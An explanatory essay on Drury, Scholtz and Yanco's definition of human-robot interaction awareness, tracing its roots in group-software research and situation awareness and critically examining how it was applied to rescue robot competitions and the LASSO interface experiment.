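# Drury, Scholtz and Yanco's definition of awareness in human-robot interaction

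## What does the definition say, and where did it come from?

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of how people direct, supervise and work with robots. A basic problem is that the person driving a robot often cannot see it. *LASSOing HRI*, by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, describes a house that an earthquake has left too unsafe for people to enter. Robots search it for survivors while the operators stay outside and learn about the robots only through the interface. If the screen doesn't show that a robot has caught its left track on a beam, the operator won't know. In earlier work by Yanco and Drury, operators on a time-sensitive search-and-rescue task spent an average of 30% of their time solely on working out, or working out again, what situation the robot was in.

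In *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Drury, Scholtz and Yanco tried to define what a robot's operator needs to know and what information the robot needs in return. They called this human-robot interaction (HRI) awareness, divided it into five parts, and applied the definition to data from a 2002 rescue robot competition. Jill Drury worked at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation; Jean Scholtz at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; and Holly Yanco in the computer science department of the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Between them they worked on robotics, human-computer interaction and group software, and the definition came from the study of group software.

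### A definition borrowed from group software

The study of software that helps groups of people work together is called computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW. A shared text editor is one of the simplest examples of such software. In *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, Dourish and Bellotti (1992) observed groups of three designers planning an unstaffed post office in an editor called ShrEdit. The designers sat in separate places and talked over an audio or video link. They could see each other's typing almost immediately, but not each other's cursors. They often moved between working more or less alone and working closely on a single item, which required them to keep track of what the others were doing. Dourish and Bellotti called this awareness, "an understanding of the activities of others" that gives a person a context for their own.

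People working around a table keep track of what the others are doing with hardly any effort. Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, gave three reasons why this is much harder through a computer. The equipment passes on only a fraction of what people would see and hear in a room. Someone working on a screen also gives off less information than someone moving real objects. And the software often fails to show even the limited information it has.

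The list still applies fairly well when one of the colleagues is a robot. A camera shows only a small part of the scene. A stuck robot doesn't express frustration or worry. Its battery or tilt readings may never appear on the operator's screen. So there is a decent case for treating a robot's interface as a kind of group software, because the operator and the robot share a task at the same time, often in different places, and each receives only what the system transmits.

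The 2003 paper has a long table of definitions of awareness from CSCW, including Dourish and Bellotti's. Drury, Scholtz and Yanco adapted theirs from Drury's 2001 doctoral thesis, which was about evaluating software that people use together in real time. In *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction*, an overview of the same project, they say they "started with" the thesis definition. Its informal version defines awareness as one participant's understanding of another participant's presence, identity and activities.

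### How situation awareness came into it

In the later papers, HRI awareness appears to have a different origin, as a refinement of situation awareness (SA), a concept from the study of pilots and air traffic controllers. The most widely accepted definition of SA, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will stand in the near future. For example, a robot operator might notice that the left-hand sonar reading has dropped, understand that a wall is close by on the left, and predict that the robot will hit it if it turns now.

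Endsley's definition appears in the 2003 paper only as one entry in the table. The link to SA came later. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004) wrote that an operator and a robot need "a shared situational awareness", then introduced the five parts as the framework for studying it. They didn't compare the framework with Endsley's definition.

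In 2006, Drury, Riek and Rackliffe explained in *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* why Endsley's definition hadn't suited their work on drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs). They argued that it assumes the human is the only intelligent entity in the system who needs information about the rest of it, whereas a robot also needs information about its environment, any other robots on the team, and what the humans want. They also pointed out that Endsley's air traffic controllers mostly sit in one room, so her definition has no place for teammates somewhere else unless they count as "elements in the environment". That phrase is very broad. With several people and several drones, it has to cover where each of them is and what each is doing at every moment, plus everything around them that affects the flying. They allowed that such breadth might be useful elsewhere, but it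 didn't help them measure what drone operators knew.

Their example is an operator who knows exactly where a drone is in relation to the ground, and has no idea that it is about to collide with another drone. Does that operator have good SA? Drury, Riek and Rackliffe wanted to be able to answer "good on terrain, none on other aircraft". (They aimed this example at their own 2003 definition as well, which they thought too coarse for aircraft.)

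In their 2007 LASSO paper, Drury and colleagues wrote that they had developed a finer-grained definition of SA in 2003 because Endsley's had "proved too general to be useful as an analysis tool" in their studies of HRI.

That may well be an honest account of what had frustrated them, but it is misleading about where the words came from, since they adapted Drury's text, not Endsley's. The objection about robots seems right, because Endsley's definition describes a person taking in a situation, and adding detail won't make it describe what a robot needs from a person. The objection that the definition is too broad is weaker, because anyone can divide a broad definition into smaller pieces, which is more or less what the drone paper does.

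Still, the later framing had a precedent. The two traditions had been linked before anyone applied either of them to rescue robots: Gutwin and Greenberg had described their concept of workspace awareness (knowing from moment to moment how another person is interacting with a shared workspace) as "a specialization of situation awareness".

### The base case and the five parts

Drury's 2001 definition needed two changes to fit robots. One was to cover any combination of one or more humans working with one or more robots in HRI, whereas CSCW deals with several humans working together.

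The other, more fundamental change is that the definition describes what a person needs to know about a robot separately from what the robot needs to know about the person. In group software, all the participants are people, so one sentence can describe what any of them needs to understand about any other. Drury and colleagues write in their overview of the project that a human brings at least a minimum of free will and cognitive ability to the collaboration, which a robot can't. People and robots therefore need to know different kinds of things about each other, and the definition has to cover each direction separately.

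The definition starts with the simplest team, one human and one robot working on a task together, which Drury, Scholtz and Yanco call the base case. For the human, HRI awareness is an understanding of the robot's location, activities, status and surroundings. For the robot, it is knowledge of the commands it needs from the human to direct its activities, and of the constraints it has to work under. Compared with the 2001 definition, the human's part keeps activities, replaces presence with location, and adds status and surroundings. It omits identity, presumably because there is only one robot to identify.

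Identity returns in the general case, which covers any number of humans and robots working together in real time. It has five parts:

- Human-robot awareness is what the humans understand of the robots' locations, identities, activities, status and surroundings, and also how certain they can be of all that. "Activities" means such things as speed, direction of travel and progress in carrying out a command. "Status" includes battery power and the condition of the sensors. "Surroundings" are whatever is close enough to matter, such as the obstacles (or victims) that a robot might bump into.
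- Human-human awareness is what the humans understand of the locations, identities and activities of their human teammates. This is the part closest to Drury's original.
- Robot-human awareness is what the robots know of the humans' commands, and of any constraints set by humans that might require a robot to change its course of action or not to comply with a command. Suppose an operator has forbidden a robot to go near a stairwell, and later absent-mindedly sends it straight there. The robot needs to have both instructions to hand, and to be able to tell which one wins.
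- Robot-robot awareness is what the robots know of any commands that other robots have given them, of the other robots' tactical plans, and of the coordination they need in order to reassign tasks on the fly. If one robot's battery dies halfway down a corridor, another has to be able to take over the remaining rooms.
- Overall mission awareness is the humans' understanding of the goals of the joint work, and of how much progress the team is making towards them from moment to moment.

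The first four parts cover the possible pairings of humans and robots, and the last covers the overall mission. An operator could know exactly where every robot is and still forget which half of the building the team has searched.

The clause about certainty matters a good deal in practice. Two operators might both believe that their robot is in the north-east room when it is next door. One knows that this is a guess from a poor map and will check before sending in a medic, while the other is sure. The first has better human-robot awareness, even though both are wrong about where the robot is.

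The definition also uses "understanding" for humans and "knowledge" for robots, which seems to follow from the point about cognitive ability. An operator has to make sense of a video picture, a sonar reading and a memory of the last corner together. Nobody expected the robots of 2003 to do that. A robot "knows" a command, in this sense, if its software holds the command and acts on it. The LASSO paper puts "aware" in quotation marks when it applies the word to robots.

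### Counting the relations

The 2003 definition refers to "the humans" and "the robots" as groups. The 2006 drone version treats each human and each aircraft separately, and reading the original the same way gives an idea of how quickly its demands grow. Ann may know where Ben is without Ben knowing where Ann is, so every pair counts twice, once in each direction.

In a team of two humans and three robots, each human needs to understand all three robots, which makes six human-robot relations, and there are six more in the other direction. The humans need to keep track of each other, which adds two, and each robot needs to know about the other two robots, which adds six. Besides these 20 relations, each human needs to keep track of the overall mission.

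| Part of the definition | 1 human, 1 robot | 2 humans, 3 robots | n humans, m robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-robot | 1 | 6 | n × m |
| Robot-human | 1 | 6 | m × n |
| Human-human | 0 | 2 | n × (n − 1) |
| Robot-robot | 0 | 6 | m × (m − 1) |
| Overall mission awareness | 1 | 2 | n |

Adding a fourth robot to the larger team raises the total from 22 to 32. Only two of the ten new items belong to the humans, one each, and the other eight belong to the robots. But each human's new item covers the robot's location, identity, activities, status and surroundings. With three robots, each operator is already supposed to follow fifteen such things and have a sense of how far to trust each one.

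(The one-human, one-robot column has a small wrinkle in it. The base case, as the authors first stated it, doesn't mention the mission. When they came back to the single-operator situation in the LASSO paper, they counted overall mission awareness as one of three relevant parts, and the table follows them.)

### Awareness violations

Drury, Scholtz and Yanco meant the definition to help explain failures, so they introduced the term "HRI awareness violation" for a case in which the system should provide some piece of awareness information and does not. There are five types, one for each part of the definition. For example, it is a human-robot violation if an operator drives the robot into a wall because no sensor covers that side, and a robot-robot violation if two robots search the same room because neither had the other's plan.

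This wording places the fault in the supply of information, not in the operator's attention or skill. Gutwin and Greenberg had set similar priorities for group software. They observed that a fighter pilot faces more information than anyone can take in, while people sharing a workspace through a computer get too little, so a designer should first make sure the information reaches them. A remote robot operator who sees through one camera seems much more like the people sharing a workspace than like the pilot.

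The definition describes awareness as something that humans *understand*, but a violation as something that the system fails to *provide*. Suppose an operator's screen shows the low battery in small grey type in a corner, and the operator never notices. That operator lacks human-robot awareness, but whether there has been a violation depends on what counts as providing information. Drury and colleagues acknowledged the underlying problem in the drone paper, where they noted that an interface may contain a piece of information but convey it so poorly that the operator has no real awareness of it. Information should probably count as provided only if a reasonably attentive operator would notice it. The definition doesn't settle this, so whoever classifies the failures has to decide.

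Somebody also has to decide which information the system "should" provide, because the five parts are general categories and don't list the requirements for any particular robot or task.

### What the definition leaves out

The 2003 definition is mainly about operators. Scholtz had distinguished five roles a person can have in relation to a robot: supervisor, operator, teammate (or peer), mechanic and bystander. People in these roles need different information. An air traffic controller, a kind of supervisor, mostly needs to know about a drone's health when the drone is in trouble and has to land at once, whereas its operator needs to follow its health throughout. A mechanic may care a great deal about a robot's status and hardly at all about the mission. A bystander gives no commands and sets no constraints, so the robot-human part of the definition, taken literally, doesn't cover them.

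The general case also assumes that everyone is working at the same time. This assumption seems to come from Drury's thesis, which dealt only with real-time software. CSCW as a whole was always broader. For example, two of the three writing systems that Dourish and Bellotti reviewed were for co-authors working at different times. In a real search, an operator who takes over at a shift change needs to know what the robot did an hour ago, which the five parts don't cover.

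Drury and colleagues say that how much HRI awareness a team needs depends on how autonomous the robot is, and that analysts should adjust their expectations accordingly. They don't say by how much, or in which direction. Yanco and Drury had proposed a measure of autonomy in 2002 (the percentage of time for which a robot carries out a task on its own), but a rule for converting that percentage into an amount of awareness is missing. A simple rule may not exist, because autonomy plausibly reduces how much an operator needs to know about nearby obstacles but seems to increase how much they need to know about the robot's activities. The LASSO paper treats understanding what the robot is doing as especially important when the robot is working autonomously, because the operator hasn't chosen each movement and may not know the reason for it.

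Prediction is absent as well, which is odd given the definition's neighbours. Projection into the near future is the third of Endsley's levels, and Gutwin and Greenberg's workspace awareness includes knowing what other people are going to do next. In the 2003 definition, the nearest thing to it is in the robot-robot part, where robots are supposed to know one another's tactical plans. The humans get no such entitlement. They need to understand where a robot is and how fast it is moving, and any conclusion about where it will be in ten seconds is left to them. (The drone version puts prediction in.)

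Finally, under the definition, robots need very little information about people. A human should understand a robot's location, status and surroundings, but a robot needs only the human's commands and constraints. It doesn't have to detect where its human teammates are standing, or whether one of them is tired, distracted or hurt. This hardly matters when the operator is outside the building and the robot is inside, but it matters a great deal when they share a room, because the robot could meet every requirement in the robot-human part of the definition and still have no information about the person directly behind it.

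## How was it used to explain what went wrong with rescue robots?

Drury, Scholtz and Yanco first applied their definition to the 2002 Robot Rescue Competition, run by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The task was urban search and rescue (USAR), or finding victims in damaged buildings. Each team drove its robots through an indoor test arena from a station out of sight of the arena. The arena's yellow section resembled a slightly damaged office, the orange section had a second storey with holes in the floor, and the red section was mostly rubble. The victims were mannequins, some with heating pads or tape recorders playing calls for help. Judges gave points for finding victims and took points off for bumping into them or damaging the arena.

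Eight teams competed, and the researchers analysed the four that reached the final rounds. Each had three 15-minute runs, so the study covers about three hours of driving. The researchers filmed the operators, their screens and the robots, and collected the judges' score sheets. They also drew maps by hand of where each robot went and where it got into trouble. Nearly all the operators drove systems their own team had developed. The exception was a fire chief attending the competition, who agreed to try two of the systems.

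### Three incidents

Team A had a wheeled robot that carried four Sony AIBOs (robot dogs) on a rack at the back. The operator could undock a dog and drive it separately. On one outing, a piece of Plexiglas trapped the dog. The interface for the dogs had only a video picture and driving controls. Clear plastic barely shows up on video, so the operator can tell only that the dog has stopped making progress.

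Team B's operator moved the robot's camera by tapping the edges of a window on a touch screen. The software for showing video in that window wasn't ready in time, so the window was blank and the operator watched the video on a separate monitor. At one point the operator left the camera pointing 90 degrees to the side and kept driving. The video showed what was beside the robot, so the operator couldn't see obstacles in front of it. Yanco and Drury, in *Rescuing Interfaces*, a review of three years of the competition, write that this lasted several minutes and that nothing on the interface indicated where the camera was pointing. Team B added pan, tilt and zoom indicators the following year.

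In the third incident, the expert trying out the robots drove one straight through a Plexiglas panel. The video showed a clear path. The robot's sensors had in fact picked up the panel, and it appeared on the sensor map, but the map was on another screen. (This sounds like Team B's system, which had its sensor map and its video on different monitors.)

The camera incident is a very clear awareness violation because the operator needed to know the camera angle and the interface didn't show it. The panel is a much less clear case.

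### What each part of the definition picked up

Human-robot awareness was the part of the definition used most to explain what went wrong. All three incidents are failures of this kind of awareness, since the operator misunderstood the robot's status or surroundings.

The competition could not test human-human awareness because each of the four teams used only one operator. The rules penalised teams for using more.

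It couldn't test robot-robot awareness either, although the organisers tried to encourage teams of robots by giving a bonus when different robots found different victims. Teams with several robots mostly drove them one after another. Team C came closest to running two at once. Its operator gave one robot a destination and then turned to the other while the first was still moving. But even these robots didn't coordinate with each other, so neither had plans or commands to pass on.

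Overall mission awareness was partly testable. Everyone knew the goal, but it was harder to know how much of the arena was left to search, which a map could help with. Drury and colleagues report that operators whose systems had maps navigated the arena more successfully, though this is based on only four teams. Team D, which covered the most ground, had entered its map beforehand, and the judges penalised it in one round for looking at the arena in advance.

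For the remaining type, robot-human awareness, the evidence was collisions. The reasoning was that a robot should respect certain constraints, including walls and victims, so a robot that hits a wall has failed to take a constraint into account. But the definition refers to constraints that *humans* set, and a wall alone isn't one. The argument can hold in some cases. Team B's robot had a "safe" mode, in which the operator steered and the robot used its sensors to avoid obstacles. Choosing that mode sets a constraint, and a collision then means that the robot didn't keep to it. In plain teleoperation, where the human does all the driving, it's hard to see what the robot was supposed to know.

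The same collisions were also used as evidence of poor human-robot awareness, because the operator didn't know the wall was there. One collision can show both problems, but when it is counted under both headings, a designer can't tell from the count whether to fix the screen or the robot.

### Bumps and sensors

If missing information causes collisions, robots with better sensors should have fewer. Drury, Scholtz and Yanco checked this by comparing each team's bumping penalties with its sensors. They expected Team B to come first based on its sensors, but it came third, and they explained the discrepancy afterwards.

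The penalties below are totals over the three runs, from figures Yanco and Drury published later. The last column is all penalties divided by the floor area the team covered, since a robot that goes further has more things to hit.

| Team (2002) | Sensing and maps | Minor penalties | Major penalties | Penalties per 1,000 sq ft covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Video; laser scanner and map on the large robot | 19 | 1 | 11.4 |
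| B | Colour and thermal cameras; map of blocked directions | 9 | 9 | 12.5 |
| C | Video, sonar, infrared; map | 6 | 1 | 5.7 |
| D | Video; map entered beforehand | 30 | 0 | 11.1 |

Team B has the second-fewest penalties, but it ranks last if a major penalty counts four times as much as a minor one, as it does in Yanco and Drury's weighting. Relative to area, three of the teams are almost level, and only Team C stands out.

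Team C's advantage may have little to do with what its operator knew. Yanco and Drury point out that its robots were small and round and could turn in place, which made them less likely to catch a side on something than Team B's larger, rectangular robot. A list of sensors also can't explain why Team B had no major penalties in its first run, six in its second and three in its third, since it used the same model of robot throughout.

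The prediction failed the first time it was tested. This doesn't refute the idea that better sensing prevents collisions, because the four teams differed in nearly every way. But the explanation is less convincing than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers already knew the result when they looked for an explanation.

### A coding scheme for RoboCup 2003

The researchers first analysed the 2002 videos by assigning every second of every run to a category. They used broad codes for activities such as navigating, finding victims or handling failures, and finer codes for the small actions within them. Yanco, Drury and Scholtz's longer study of the competition, *Beyond Usability Evaluation* (2004), also measured how much of the arena each team covered and how long operators spent giving directions. The second-by-second coding produced fewer insights than the researchers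 had hoped. They kept returning to the moments when something went wrong, so from 2003 they coded only those.

Scholtz and colleagues used the term "critical incident" for any situation in which the robot could damage itself, a victim or the environment, though the definition varies a little from paper to paper. Strictly, this includes successes, such as squeezing safely through a very narrow gap. They made notes on some successes but coded only the failures.

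Each incident received two labels: the type of awareness that was missing, from the five parts of the definition, and the type of task. There were five task types:

- Local navigation covers slipping, sliding or bumping in a tight spot, without much delay.
- Global navigation covers losing track of where the robot is in the arena, for example by driving out of bounds or searching the same area twice.
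- An obstacle encounter is a case in which something holds the robot up, typically because it is stuck.
- Vehicle state covers a robot that is tipped over, unstable or has damaged sensors.
- Victim identification covers mistakes about whether there is a victim, or what condition the victim is in.

They applied the scheme to the rescue competition at RoboCup 2003 in Padua, Italy. Twelve of the thirteen teams took part in the study, and the analysis covers the top three. Each had two semifinal runs and two final runs of up to 20 minutes, which makes 12 runs. (The paper calls these teams A, B and C as well, but they are not the 2002 teams.)

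The teams' interfaces were very different. Team A's operator wore goggles and turned the robot's cameras by moving his head. Team B's operator watched two video feeds, one from a camera pointing down at the robot. Team C had the most elaborate equipment, with a laser range finder, sonar, a camera that covered all directions and a map for marking victims.

| Task type | Team A | Team B | Team C | Total |
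|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local navigation | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Obstacle encounter | 6 | 9 | 11 | 26 |
| Vehicle state | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Global navigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Victim identification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 26 | 53 |

The paper's text gives 52 incidents, but its table adds up to 53. Either way, something went wrong about once every four and a half minutes, if the runs used their full time.

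Two coders looked for incidents and found 52 between them. Both found 37 of these, or 71%, while one alone found six and the other alone found nine. That isn't bad for spotting trouble in video, but a single coder would have missed six or nine of these incidents, depending on which coder it was. If the coders' misses were independent, both probably missed one or two more. They could well have missed more than that, since an incident that is hard for one person to see is probably hard for the other.

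Once they had found the same incident, they agreed almost perfectly on how to label it. For 22 incidents that both had found and coded independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.926. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. With 22 incidents, a kappa of 0.926 means that the coders disagreed about exactly one. Two disagreements would lower pₒ to 0.909, and kappa can never be higher than pₒ.

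Both coders classed every incident as a human-robot problem. When two people use only one label, their observed agreement (pₒ) and the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) are both 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The 0.926 can therefore only describe agreement on the task types. It is good evidence that two people can tell a stuck robot from a tipped one, but it gives no evidence that they can tell human-robot awareness from robot-human awareness, or either of them from mission awareness, because the coders never had to make those distinctions.

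Scholtz and colleagues explain why they found only one type of awareness problem. Human-human problems were impossible because each team had one operator, and robot-robot problems were impossible because the robots didn't communicate interactively with one another. They judged that robot-human awareness didn't apply because the robots weren't autonomous and had only basic driving and sensor commands to interpret. They also took the operators' understanding of the mission to be high throughout, because finding and mapping victims was so straightforward.

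The set-up had ruled out four of the five options before anyone watched the recordings. That is reasonable as a description of the competition, but it means we learn very little about the incidents from the statement that "every incident was a human-robot problem". The statement also fits poorly with the 2003 paper, in which a robot hitting a wall counted as a robot-human failure. Some of the 2002 robots could avoid obstacles by themselves, which may justify part of the difference.

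### Does lack of awareness explain the failures?

In the abstract of their 2003 paper, Drury, Scholtz and Yanco attribute "most" of the critical incidents to a lack of awareness, but in the discussion they attribute "all" of them to it. Drury and colleagues also write "all" in their overview of the project. Only "most" leaves room for other causes, such as a slippery ramp or a clumsy turn.

"All" looks too strong. Yanco and Drury later wrote that operators with good situation awareness still occasionally damaged the arena or their robots, or did things that would have hurt a real victim. The RoboCup results also suggest this. Team B had the fewest incidents even though its interface presented by far the least information, while Team C, with all its sensors, had more than twice as many. Scholtz and colleagues found Team B's low number of vehicle-state incidents counter-intuitive, and noted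 that its robot had impressive mobility. A robot that climbs well can avoid incidents even when its operator knows less.

The sensor map showed the Plexiglas panel, but the expert plainly didn't know it was in front of the robot. Strictly, this wasn't an awareness violation, because the system had provided the information.

Information on a second screen arguably doesn't count as provided. Yanco and Drury observed that operators concentrate on the video and are unlikely to check another monitor often, so a designer who puts a warning there should expect people to miss it. This seems right as design advice. But if "provided" comes to mean "provided in such a way that the operator noticed", then every case of an operator not noticing something becomes a violation, and the claim that violations explain the failures may become true by definition. The coding scheme already has some of this problem,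 since Scholtz and colleagues define global navigation as the operator's knowledge of the robot's position, and local navigation partly as the operator's understanding of the local environment.

The method is also prone to hindsight. Analysts start from something that went wrong and ask what the operator didn't know, and they can find an answer for nearly any collision. They don't count how often operators lacked the same information and came to no harm. Suppose an operator doesn't know what is behind the robot for 80% of a run, and nine out of ten rear collisions happen during that time. That is only slightly more than the eight one would expect if not knowing made no difference. Yanco and Drury did observe more rear bumps on robots without rear-facing cameras, which is better evidence because it compares robots that supplied the information with robots that didn't.

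The researchers had few ways to find out what operators were thinking during a competition. They couldn't do anything that might affect a team's chances, so they couldn't ask operators to think aloud or pause a run to ask where they believed the robot was. They held a short interview after each run, when the operator had to clear the area for the next team. They therefore mostly had to infer what an operator knew from what the robot did.

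They also argued that having developers at the controls made their findings stronger. Developers know their own system better than anyone, so their performance is an upper bound, and an interface that confuses them will very likely confuse a firefighter. This is a good argument that the problems were real, but it helps less in deciding which ones matter most, because a firefighter might have quite different problems.

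Giuseppina Carla Gini reviewed *Using competitions to study human-robot interaction in urban search and rescue* (2005), a magazine article about the method. She suspected that most of the errors came from a lack of suitable sensor feedback to the user, more than from general limitations of the interfaces, but she wanted more data to settle the question. The 2002 incidents include both kinds of problem. The robot dog's interface had no sensor display that could have revealed the Plexiglas. The sensor map did show the panel, but in a place where the expert wasn't looking.

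### From incidents to design guidelines

If missing information causes the failures, then supplying it should reduce them. Testing this is more convincing than sorting past collisions into types. After the 2002 competition, the researchers recommended giving the operator a map of where the robot has been, more information about its immediate surroundings, and sensor readings that the software has already combined, so that the operator doesn't have to combine them mentally. They also recommended using fewer windows in the interface and helping the operator choose how much autonomy to give the robot.

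The RoboCup incidents led Scholtz and colleagues to more specific suggestions. Team A's operator could point a camera at the robot's own front wheels and see them next to an obstacle, which got the robot through some extremely tight spaces, so one guideline is to give the operator a frame of reference for the robot's position. Another is to let the robot inspect its own body, because operators often couldn't tell what it had caught on. They realized it was stuck when the picture didn't change or they heard the motors revving. Displays should also show the robot's tilt, its traction and which way the camera is pointing, and should combine information from several sensors. The interface should switch to the rear camera automatically when the robot reverses, because Team A's operator had to switch by hand.

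Yanco and Drury added advice on layout: use one monitor, make the video window large, don't let windows cover each other, and design for the intended user instead of the developer. Where there are several robots, use one to look at another. In 2004 an operator with two snake robots did exactly this when one got stuck, leaving one control station and walking over to the other to see what had caught it. (Team A's operator in 2002 had spare dogs, and might have done the same for the one under the Plexiglas.)

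The evidence that the advice works is encouraging but fairly limited. Between 2002 and 2003, the AAAI competition's Team B put its video and sensor map on one screen, finished its mapping software and added the camera indicators. Its major penalties fell from nine in three runs to two in five runs. But the team also had another year of practice, and the arena was 30% smaller. The support for large video windows is weaker, because Yanco and Drury found no strong correlation between window size and a team's performance in a given year.

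*A field study of two techniques for situation awareness for robot navigation* (2005) followed up at RoboCup 2004 by examining robot systems that built maps automatically from sonar and laser readings, and systems that used an overhead camera as a frame of reference. Both techniques reduced critical incidents in local navigation and obstacle encounters. The researchers advised caution because this was again a field study of competing teams, and they planned a more controlled laboratory experiment.

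## Can each kind of awareness be measured from what operators say?

In *Where am I?*, Yanco and Drury (2004) studied rescue robot operators through usability tests, in which researchers give people a task and watch where the system causes them trouble. The operators spent 30% of their time only on gaining or regaining awareness. They knew less about the space behind the robot than about the space in front or at the sides. They didn't use the automatically generated maps to improve their awareness, and they had trouble keeping up with the robot when it was in autonomous mode.

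The 30% figure measures how much time operators spent gaining awareness, not how much awareness they had. An operator who never stops to look around may understand the situation very well, or may have no idea that anything is wrong. The figure also combines everything an operator has to keep track of, so researchers need a separate score for each kind of information to find out which kind an interface fails to convey.

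### From the definition to a coding scheme

Drury, Keyes and Yanco devised a way to measure awareness from what operators say for an experiment they published in 2007. They called it LASSO, after its five categories: location, activities, surroundings, status and overall mission. The 2003 definition also has five parts, but it divides awareness differently. LASSO's first four categories all belong to one part of the definition, human-robot awareness, and overall mission awareness is a separate part. Human-human and robot-robot awareness don't arise when one person drives one robot.

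Robot-human awareness does arise, but Drury and colleagues left it out. They assumed that the robots were receiving the operator's commands and already had enough programmed constraints. They didn't test this assumption, and listening to operators would have been a poor way to do so. It makes more sense to check a robot's software to see whether it has registered a command.

For the human side, the researchers used think-aloud, a technique in which participants say what they are looking at, what they are thinking, why they are doing what they do and how they feel about it (Keyes, Micire and colleagues, 2010, *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Interface Evolution*). As at the competitions, they filmed the runs and mapped each robot's path and collisions. They then transcribed what participants said, treating each block of statements on one topic as one remark.

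Coders marked every remark as positive, negative or neutral in each of the five categories. Neutral means that the remark doesn't bear on the category, or doesn't reveal enough to judge. The main rules were:

- Location is about landmarks. An operator who correctly recognised a place got a positive code, and one who was unsure where the robot was got a negative code.
- Activities are about how the robot is moving and whether it is getting anywhere. Noticing that the robot had stopped was positive. Failing to understand how it was moving, especially when it was driving itself, was negative.
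- Surroundings are about obstacles. It was positive to know that the robot would hit something if it carried on, and negative not to know what was blocking it.
- Status covers the robot's health, its current mode and what it can do in that mode. One operator insisted that the robot could fit through a hole, unaware that its "safe" mode was holding it back. This was negative.
- Overall mission is about progress towards the goal. One operator admitted to having become so absorbed in driving as to lose sight of the task of finding victims, which was also negative.

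Drury and colleagues found location and surroundings particularly hard to tell apart, since "where is the robot?" can be a question about either. They settled on using landmarks to identify awareness of location and obstacles to identify awareness of surroundings, because an operator can know exactly which corridor the robot is in and still not notice that it is about to hit a wall.

It also helped to code each remark in all five categories, because the coders no longer had to decide which one it was mainly about. (In the competition studies, each incident had received a single awareness label.)

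### One remark, five codes

Suppose an operator says, "I know the robot isn't hitting anything, but I'm unable to move." The coders look at the video and the map to see whether the robot is in fact touching something, and then code the remark as follows:

| Category | If the robot is touching nothing | If the robot is touching an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Neutral | Neutral |
| Activities | Positive | Positive |
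| Surroundings | Positive | Negative |
| Status | Negative | Negative |
| Overall mission | Neutral | Neutral |

Drury and colleagues discuss only the surroundings and status codes for this remark, but the other codes follow from their general rules. The activities code is positive because the operator has noticed that the robot isn't moving. The status code is negative in both columns because the operator doesn't know why it won't move. The usual reason was safe mode, which stops the robot when it gets very close to an obstacle.

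The surroundings code shows why what operators say needs to be checked against the video. The operator says the same words with the same confidence in both cases but is wrong in one.

The scheme deals less well with uncertainty. An operator who admits to being lost gets a negative code for location, and an operator who confidently mistakes one doorway for another presumably gets the same code. The 2003 definition has a clause about certainty that would distinguish the two cases, but LASSO has no code for certainty.

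### What the experiment found

Seven men and one woman took part, all with search and rescue experience. Each drove two robots, one with each interface, through an indoor test arena. They had 25 minutes to find as many victims as possible, then five minutes to return the robot to a place they had already seen. The researchers had not told them beforehand that they would need to remember the way. The researchers varied which interface came first and where the robot started.

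The map-centred interface put a three-dimensional map in the middle of the screen, with blue blocks for obstacles and a small red robot among them. The video window sat inside the map and swung round as the camera turned. The video-centred interface had a large, fixed video window with sensor readings just below it and a map at the edge of the screen.

Keyes and colleagues identify the map-centred interface as the Idaho National Laboratory's and the video-centred one as their own. So the research team was comparing its own design with another laboratory's, and it also coded the operators' remarks. The coders almost certainly knew which interface an operator was using, because operators complained about the blue blocks.

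The operators made 100 remarks with the map interface and 92 with the video interface. The table gives the percentage of remarks that got each code, with the number of remarks in brackets for the video interface. (For the map interface, the two are the same.)

| Category | Map: positive | Map: negative | Video: positive | Video: negative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 15% | 18% | 14.1% (13) | 14.1% (13) | .7 |
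| Activities | 6% | 3% | 15.2% (14) | 1.1% (1) | .02 |
| Surroundings | 12% | 21% | 29.3% (27) | 23.9% (22) | .13 |
| Status | 2% | 6% | 1.1% (1) | 9.8% (9) | .28 |
| Overall mission | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3.2% (3) | .91 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two interfaces were alike. At the usual threshold of .05, only the difference in activities is statistically significant, and it favours the video interface. Even this result is a little shaky, because there were five tests. If the tests were independent and the interfaces didn't differ, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below .05.

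In their abstract, however, Drury and colleagues conclude that the map interface is more effective for location and status, and the video interface for surroundings and activities. Very little evidence supports the conclusion about the map interface.

Drury and colleagues report "81.8% more" positive status remarks with the map interface. This is 2% divided by 1.1%, or two remarks against one. One more positive remark from anyone using the video interface would have put that interface slightly ahead. There were also fewer negative remarks with the map interface, six against nine, but this is a small difference among eight people. Drury and colleagues also write that status awareness depends on whether the interface displays things like the mode and the battery level, not on the map or the video. If so, a difference in status awareness wouldn't be evidence for maps.

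On location, operators made 15 positive and 18 negative remarks with the map interface, and 13 of each with the video interface. The share of positive remarks was therefore 45% with the map and 50% with the video. Drury and colleagues attribute the extra negative remarks to the map system's poorer video, since people often recognised a place by seeing it again. That is plausible, and it may be the more useful finding, because operators seem to need the video as well as the map to know where the robot is.

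None of this shows that the interfaces were equally good for location, status or surroundings, because an experiment with eight operators could easily have missed a real difference. Drury and colleagues probably made this more likely by using a t-test for two separate groups, although the same people used both systems. A paired test would have compared each operator's results on the two systems, removing some of the variation between talkative and quiet people.

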